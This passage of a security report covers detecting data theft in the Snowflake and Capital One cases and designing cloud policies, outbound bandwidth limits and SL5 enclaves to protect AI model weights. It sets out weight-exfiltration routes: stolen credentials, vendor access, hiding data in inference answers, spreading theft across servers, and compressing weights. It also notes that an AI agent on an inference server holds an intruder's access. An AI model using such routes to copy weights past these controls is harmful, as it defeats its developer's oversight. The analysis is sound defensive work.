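Each search in Mandiant's guide returns harmless activity too, and the guide gives several warnings about this:

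- SnowSQL, which the thieves used for bulk copying, also appeared in early 2023 on accounts that nobody had compromised. Its name alone is weak evidence.
- Backup tasks and data-transfer programs use the same commands for writing files as the thieves did. Mandiant had to filter out several of these programs.
- Heavy use of computing power does not necessarily indicate theft. The number of rows that a query returns is a better guide.
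- Searching for repeated queries by username gives poor results, because the stolen account may run the same queries every day for its owner.

Filtering can make search results few enough for a person to read. When Mandiant searched for long-running queries, removing the two noisiest programs cut the results from about 60,000 to around 500. One of the two was Snowflake's connector for the Python programming language, so the filter would also have hidden a thief who used that connector.

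Program names may also be logged incorrectly. Mandiant found "C:\\Program" recorded as the name of a program on a compromised account, and thinks Snowflake may have cut off DBeaver's name at a space. An alarm that matched only "DBeaver" would have missed this entry. Datadog Security Labs suggests reviewing all the programs in the session records for unusual use. It also warns that IP addresses change hands, so a match with a known bad address needs further investigation.

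Some of the guide's searches need correcting before use. The one for staging looks for the text "CREATE STAGE", which does not match the thieves' command, CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE, though the guide has a separate search for temporary stages. The searches for compression use undefined abbreviations for two tables, so Snowflake would reject these searches as printed.

The only network-based searches Mandiant kept were those for failed logins and password guessing, which it considered reliable. They would have done little here, since the thieves already had working passwords. A better alarm would flag password-only logins from new addresses. *Detection surface*, an unofficial guide to monitoring Snowflake, recommends watching for each of these signs, and the recorded logins had both.

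The same guide suggests an alert for COPY INTO commands that write to an external stage. That alert would have missed the 2024 thieves, who used an internal stage.

The records also arrive late. *Detection surface* puts the delay at about 45 minutes for both logins and queries, though the figure for logins may be too low. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a terabyte in 2 hours and 13 minutes, so about a third of it would be gone before the first query appeared in the records. If the company searched the records once an hour and an analyst needed 30 minutes to respond, the total delay could reach 2 hours and 15 minutes, by which time the thief would have the whole terabyte.

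The real thefts were probably slower. In one case Mandiant saw duplicate queries on three separate days, so an alarm on the first day could have interrupted the theft, even with these delays.

### Cutting off access automatically

A program can respond faster than an analyst. AWS Study Group's *Credential Exfiltration*, another training exercise, includes an event rule that fires when GuardDuty reports a server's credentials being used outside Amazon. The rule can start a program that changes the role's permissions.

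The program can do this in several ways. It can deny the role all permissions, but AWS warns that this affects every server that uses the role. It can revoke the role's current sessions, which makes AWS refuse any keys issued before a certain time. It can also deny one session by name. For a role on a server, the session's name is the server's identifier, so the denial also covers new keys that the same server collects.

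| Automatic response | Thompson | The firewall server | Other servers with the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the role everything | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Revoke keys issued before now | Blocked until she collects new ones | Blocked until it has new ones | Blocked until they have new ones |
| Deny the firewall server's session | Blocked | Blocked | Unaffected |

Revoking the keys would have been a weak response at Capital One, because Thompson could have collected new ones through the faulty firewall once Amazon issued them. Denying the server's session would have lasted longer and given the bank time to repair the firewall.

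When an alarm is false, all three responses interrupt legitimate work. AWS notes that authorized users sometimes export a server's credentials for legitimate requests. A change of network route can also make many servers appear to be outside Amazon at the same time. A program that cut off every role with such a finding could then stop much of a bank's computing within minutes. Since 2021 GuardDuty has learned the usual locations of credentials to reduce these findings, but it will not yet have learned a new route.

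An attacker with the firewall server's keys could also cause an outage deliberately by using them once from outside Amazon, which would make the bank's program shut off the server's access.

A narrower denial reduces both risks. The program could refuse the role's requests only when they come from outside the company's networks, so the server keeps working. But a company that has prepared and tested this rule has little reason to wait for a finding before turning it on. If the company leaves it on permanently, the thief gets no files instead of five minutes' worth.

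A Snowflake customer could automate a similar response by disabling the user or activating a stricter network policy. A false alarm about an employee would lock out one person, which is easier to fix than a stopped server. The customer could therefore respond automatically to weaker evidence for employees, such as a new address followed by a burst of SHOW GRANT commands, but have an analyst check before cutting off an automated account that other systems depend on.

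## The same controls on a bucket of model weights

Most of these controls would be easier to apply to model weights than to a bank's customer records, because very few networks need to read the weights. But the controls would have to stop more capable attackers.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its protections for weights in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter set of rules called the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The announcement names a few of them:

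- Two-party authorization, so that nobody can get access to the weights alone.
- Binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs.
- Stricter procedures for changing the company's systems.
- Limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

Anthropic presents most of these controls as established good practice, but considers the limits on outbound traffic more specific to model weights. A model is a very large file, so a low limit makes it slow to steal. The limits were still "preliminary" in 2025, and Anthropic said in its longer report that it expected the first version of its protections to have faults.

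The announcement doesn't specify the size of the limits or the storage system, so the example below uses a hypothetical developer and its buckets.

### How weights differ from customer records

| | The stolen customer data | A leading model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Perhaps 100 GB at Capital One, terabytes across Snowflake's customers | About 1 TB or more |
| Location | Many buckets and tables | One set of files, with a few copies |
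| Legitimate readers | Employees, partners, vendors and many programs | Training and inference clusters |
| Value of a tenth of it | Exposes about a tenth of the people | Probably not a working model |
| Attacker | One person, or a small criminal group | Possibly a state |

Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, and a cluster is a large group of servers that work together.

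Estimates of the size of a leading model's weights vary. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, puts them at hundreds of gigabytes or more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) assumes about 1 TB. A reader of that post cited Elon Musk's claim that Grok-3 and Grok-4 each have 3 trillion parameters (the learned numbers), which would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. The same reader noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions "multi-terabyte" weights. One terabyte is a cautious figure for the example, since a larger model would take longer to steal.

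Source restrictions are easier to apply to model weights because few people or systems need to read them. A company with a customer database has to let in employees, business partners and outside software, and each exception gives a thief another way in. Nobody outside the developer needs the weights file, because customers can use the model without reading it. The rule can therefore allow only a few networks.

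Source restrictions are less sufficient for model weights because of who might try to steal them. The thieves who tried Okta's Drift token soon gave up because they had plenty of other targets. Only a few companies own a leading model, so a thief who fails from outside has good reason to look for a way inside. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with budgets of up to $1 billion.

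The permitted networks may also be large. Thousands of inference servers may run the model, and each group of servers running it holds a full copy. These servers constantly process text from strangers. A fault in the software that handles the text could let an attacker run commands on them, much as the faulty firewall did at Capital One.

### The rules for one checkpoint

Suppose a developer has a finished 1 TB checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The developer has a training VPC in Virginia and inference VPCs in Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. It keeps a copy of the checkpoint in a bucket in each region, because a gateway endpoint reaches only buckets in its own region. In each region, a small publishing VPC receives new checkpoints over a private link and uploads them to the bucket. The buckets are in an Amazon account that holds nothing else.

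This bucket policy protects the Virginia copy. The two identifiers stand for the training VPC and the Virginia inference VPC.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "RefuseReadsFromOtherNetworks",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject*", "s3:ListBucket*"],
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::weights-virginia",
      "arn:aws:s3:::weights-virginia/*"
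    ],
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {
        "aws:SourceVpc": ["vpc-0a1b2c3d", "vpc-0e4f5a6b"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The bank's policy needed four tests, but this one needs only the VPC test. It lists no office addresses, so researchers have to study the weights on a server in the training VPC. It also has no exceptions for Amazon's services, so a backup service that reads the bucket from Amazon's own network would probably fail. The developer should make backups from inside the training VPC instead.

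Three organization-wide rules support the bucket policy:

- An RCP refuses reads from any bucket in the weights account unless they come through an endpoint in the part of the organization that trains and runs models.
- An SCP ties each server's role credentials to that server's VPC and private address. Programs in a cluster sometimes get credentials in another way, and this rule doesn't cover those.
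- Another SCP stops everyone in the weights account from changing the bucket policies, the key policies or the logging, except through one role. The developer would have to arrange for two people to approve each use of that role.

The endpoint policies limit what the servers can do with S3. This is the one for the Virginia inference VPC.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "AllowOnlyReadingTheWeights",
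    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::weights-virginia",
      "arn:aws:s3:::weights-virginia/*"
    ],
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplelab"}
    }
  }
}
```

The inference servers can't upload anything through this endpoint, even to the developer's own buckets. The imaginary bank's endpoint policy allowed requests to any bucket the bank owned. If the developer used a policy like that and had a public bucket for research papers, an intruder whose role could write to that bucket could copy the weights there and download them from outside the network. The servers do need to send logs somewhere, and each destination the developer adds is another possible route for stealing the weights.

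The training and inference programs decrypt the weights themselves, and the key policy denies any decryption request that doesn't come through a KMS endpoint in the training VPC or an inference VPC. Working this way means changing the programs that read the data, which would be a lot of software at a bank but is only a few programs for model weights.

RAND, a research organization, recommends similar controls for model weights. It advises companies to separate the systems that process weights from their other systems and to let only authorized users store or transfer the weights.

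### Which alarms would be useful

The developer turns on GuardDuty with S3 Protection and logs both individual file reads and requests that an endpoint refuses. It also adds its own alarm for any refused read of a weights bucket. At a bank with 700 buckets, a refused read may be an employee's typing mistake. But only known programs on known servers read the weights, so a refusal there means either a fault or an intruder, and somebody should investigate it immediately.

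Alarms for unusual reading would be less useful for model weights than at Capital One. WAF-Role read files it did not normally open, but an inference cluster normally reads the entire model every time it starts, so an intruder's read of the entire model would look like a restart.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that some methods used to monitor ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the speeds of an AI data centre. It also points out that lost computing time complicates the decision to contain an attack. A false alarm that stopped the Virginia cluster would leave customers waiting and expensive hardware idle, so the developer may hesitate to automate the response.

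### Stolen credentials used from outside

Suppose a thief gets the role credentials of an inference server in Virginia, as Thompson did at Capital One, and tries several ways to use them.

1. The thief sends a request from a VPN to S3's public address. The request has no VPC identifier, so S3 refuses it.
2. The thief rents a server in Virginia and sends the request through a VPC endpoint there. The request now has a VPC identifier, but it belongs to the thief's VPC, so S3 refuses it too.
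3. The thief breaks into a forgotten test server elsewhere in the developer's organization and tries from there. The test server's VPC is not on the list, and the credentials don't match the server, so S3 refuses again.
4. The thief finds an old encrypted copy of the checkpoint in a badly protected backup and asks KMS to decrypt it. KMS refuses because the request came from the wrong network.

The first attempt should also raise a High finding in GuardDuty, because it uses a server's credentials outside Amazon. The developer would still have to respond, since the thief may know how to get back to the server. But no part of the model would have left, so the developer wouldn't be trying to stop a download in progress.

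### A stolen vendor token

The Drift and Anodot thieves used tokens from vendors that had permission to read their customers' data. A vendor that manages the developer's sales records has no permission to read the weights. Its token is for the sales software, and S3 would reject it.

Some vendors get a role in a customer's Amazon account, for instance to analyse its bills. A thief who stole that access could send S3 a properly signed request for the weights. The role should have no permission to read the bucket, but even if somebody had granted that permission by mistake, S3 would refuse the request because it came from the vendor's network.

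This also works against a thief on the vendor's own servers, because the weights bucket doesn't allow any vendor's network. At Klue and Metabase, an address limit would probably not have stopped such a thief, because customers had to allow the vendor's servers.

A vendor whose software installs programs on the inference servers is much more dangerous. A thief with that vendor's token might be able to run commands on a server that is allowed to read the weights, and then no source restriction would help. The developer should count that vendor's software among the systems that can reach the weights.

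### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the work as part of a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers who find security flaws. Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. Anthropic said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software.

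| What the researchers reached | What they did not reach, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Users' conversations with Claude |
| Salaries and job offers | Source code |
| Messages on Slack, a workplace chat service | Model weights |
| Business contacts and some basic user account records | |

Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Such messages could help a later attacker, for example by showing who works on a model or how employees get access to it.

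The result fits the idea that vendor access leads to business systems and not to weights, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's protections for weights would stop an attack. According to 凤凰网, Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, and the published accounts don't show that it tried to move from the business systems to the weights. The statement that Cathedral did not reach the weights also comes from Anthropic, which accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did.

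The alarms worked fairly well. In a statement quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had blocked the access the same day. It also disabled the vendors' software until they confirmed they had fixed the flaws. A same-day response limits the loss of salary records, but it would be far too slow to stop the theft of weights over a fast connection.

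Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. He called connected outside software a huge problem for everyone but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

### An intruder on an inference server

An attacker who can run commands on an inference server gets past all the source restrictions, because the server is supposed to read the weights.

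| Control | Stolen credentials used outside | Stolen vendor role | Intruder on an inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket policy | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| RCP | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| SCP that ties credentials to a server | Refuses | Does not apply | Allows |
| Key policy | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Endpoint policy | Not on the route | Not on the route | Allows reading, blocks uploads |

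The intruder may not need to read the weights from S3, since the server already has them decrypted in memory. The difficulty is getting a terabyte out of the network. The endpoint policy blocks an upload to the intruder's own bucket, and the firewall blocks connections to unknown sites.

The server still has to send answers to customers, and an intruder could hide data in them. The developer can limit how much data leaves. An AI agent working on such a server would have the same access as the intruder, so it needs the same limits.

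### Limiting how much can leave

The lower the outbound limit, the longer it takes to steal a model.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours and 13 minutes |
| 1 TB a day (93 megabits a second) | 1 day |
| 100 GB a day (9.3 megabits a second) | 10 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, an analyst who took half an hour to respond would be too late. At 100 GB a day, if an analyst read the alarm the next morning, 12 hours after the theft began, the thief would have 50 GB, or 5% of the model. That much of a model's weights is probably not much use, whereas stealing 5% of a bank's records would still harm millions of people.

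An intruder who wants to stay hidden has to go even more slowly. If customers' answers take up 80 GB of the daily 100 GB, only 20 GB is left, and the theft takes 50 days. Using the whole allowance would shorten the theft to ten days, but no customer would get an answer during that time. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* raised this objection to the usual worst-case estimates, asking whether someone wouldn't notice if every request failed for 24 hours.

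The thief can also make the file smaller. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the size of the weights, usually with some loss of quality, and would cut the ten days to five. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

A limit on outbound data has to cover the combined traffic of the whole cluster, because an attacker can take a small share of the weights from each server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, each share is only 100 MB. If every server could send 100 GB a day, they would all finish in about 86 seconds.

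### When the answers are as large as the model

The limit can't be lower than the amount of data the developer needs to send. For a popular service, that amount may be about the size of the model itself.

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, produces about 1 TB of text a day. The calculation starts with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. Rinberg allows 2 bytes per token, assumes that half the tokens are output, and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much output as OpenRouter.

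The post gives the size of a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each as 500 GB, but the correct figure is 2 TB. With that correction, the same assumptions put OpenAI's output at 4 TB a day, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could take a 1 TB model in six hours.

The reader who gave the larger model sizes also estimated that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB a day, so both the traffic and the models may be larger than Rinberg assumed. All of these figures are rough guesses from outside the companies, but by any of them, an outbound limit alone might delay a theft from a busy public service by only hours or days.

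The developer can reduce the traffic by compressing answers inside the protected network and expanding them outside it, and can then lower the limit. This works because text is easier to compress than weights. A language model compresses text well because it can predict much of it. The next table applies Rinberg's compression results to a 1 TB model.

| Method | Size after compression | Time to steal, at 1 TB of text a day | At 4 TB a day |
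|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 day | 6 hours |
| A general language model | 18% | 5.6 days | 1.4 days |
| The same model, adapted to the subject | 9% | 11 days | 2.8 days |
| Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly | 3% | 33 days | 8.3 days |

The figure for rewriting comes from answers to mathematics and programming problems, so ordinary conversations might not shrink as much. Rinberg's more cautious estimate for rewriting is 20 days. Customers might also dislike the shorter answers.

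A more extreme method sends almost no text. A small model outside the protected network drafts an answer, and the large model helps it by answering ten yes-or-no questions. Rinberg calculates that stealing the model would take 250 days if this worked reliably. But on harder tests, the method closed only 7% to 38% of the gap between the two models.

The developer can also check the model's answers for hidden data. Rinberg and Karvonen's team had a separate server test whether the model would have produced each piece of text. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days.

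### Physical limits in the SL5 draft

An intruder who takes over the computer that enforces a software limit can raise that limit.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce it. They wrote the first draft of a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale RAND introduced in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. The group behind the draft includes decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

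The draft puts the weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, in isolated networks it calls Weight Enclaves, which run only approved software. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave, so the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. Each developer sets its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Each enclave has to fit in one building. Larger transfers between enclaves go on encrypted disks carried under guard or with similar safeguards. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

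The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave. If that is false, the draft requires other controls. Rinberg's estimate suggests that the assumption may fail for a public service like ChatGPT. It is more plausible for the draft's main example, a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. The draft suggests ways to reduce the output, such as leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the results that people need.

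The hypothetical buckets would not meet this standard, even with every policy in place. The draft prohibits connections to outside networks, but the inference VPCs serve customers over the internet. The developer also can't attach its own limiter to Amazon's cables. It could send all answers through a few relay servers that count the bytes in software, but an intruder could attack that software too.

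The draft is meant to prepare companies for 2028 or 2029 and mostly covers work that takes years, such as buildings and chips. A developer could apply the bucket, key and endpoint policies much sooner, and those policies alone would stop the simpler attacks.

### Copies outside the bucket

The policies protect particular buckets, but a developer may keep copies of the same model elsewhere. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers. Morningstar doesn't say where the weights are, but a company generally needs a copy of a model wherever it runs the model.

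An SCP or RCP has no effect at Google or Microsoft. The developer has to write equivalent rules for each provider and keep them consistent, because a thief needs only the least protected copy. That copy could also be on an employee's test server or an inference server's own disk.

Weights in memory are harder to protect. The chips that run a model need the weights decrypted, and an intruder who can read the memory can copy them without sending S3 a request, so neither the bucket policy nor the file-reading logs would help. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can deny their host server access and that encrypt data before sending it to other chips. They write that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and that manufacturers do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks.

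### Administrators and the cloud provider

The SCP in the example stops an ordinary administrator of the weights account from deleting the bucket policy, but somebody has to be able to change the rules, and an administrator of the management account can remove the SCP. Two-party authorization makes removing the SCP harder for a single dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen login, but only if it also covers the management account and the system that records the approvals.

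An alarm for every policy change would help too, as long as its messages go somewhere that the same administrator can't delete them.

None of these policies restrict Amazon, whose software enforces them and whose employees maintain the servers, the storage and the key service. Encrypting the weights before they reach S3 protects the stored copy from someone who can access only the storage, but it doesn't protect the copy in the memory of a server that Amazon owns.

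Anthropic promises in its safety policy to protect strongly against corporate espionage teams. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which it identifies as hosts of Anthropic's weights, and that Anthropic probably can't stop them. An Anthropic employee disagreed, but added that they did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners' security.

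A cloud provider would risk its whole business by stealing from a customer, so the more realistic danger may be a dishonest employee at the provider or a state that has broken into it. To protect against them, a developer needs control over the buildings and hardware, which no bucket policy can provide.
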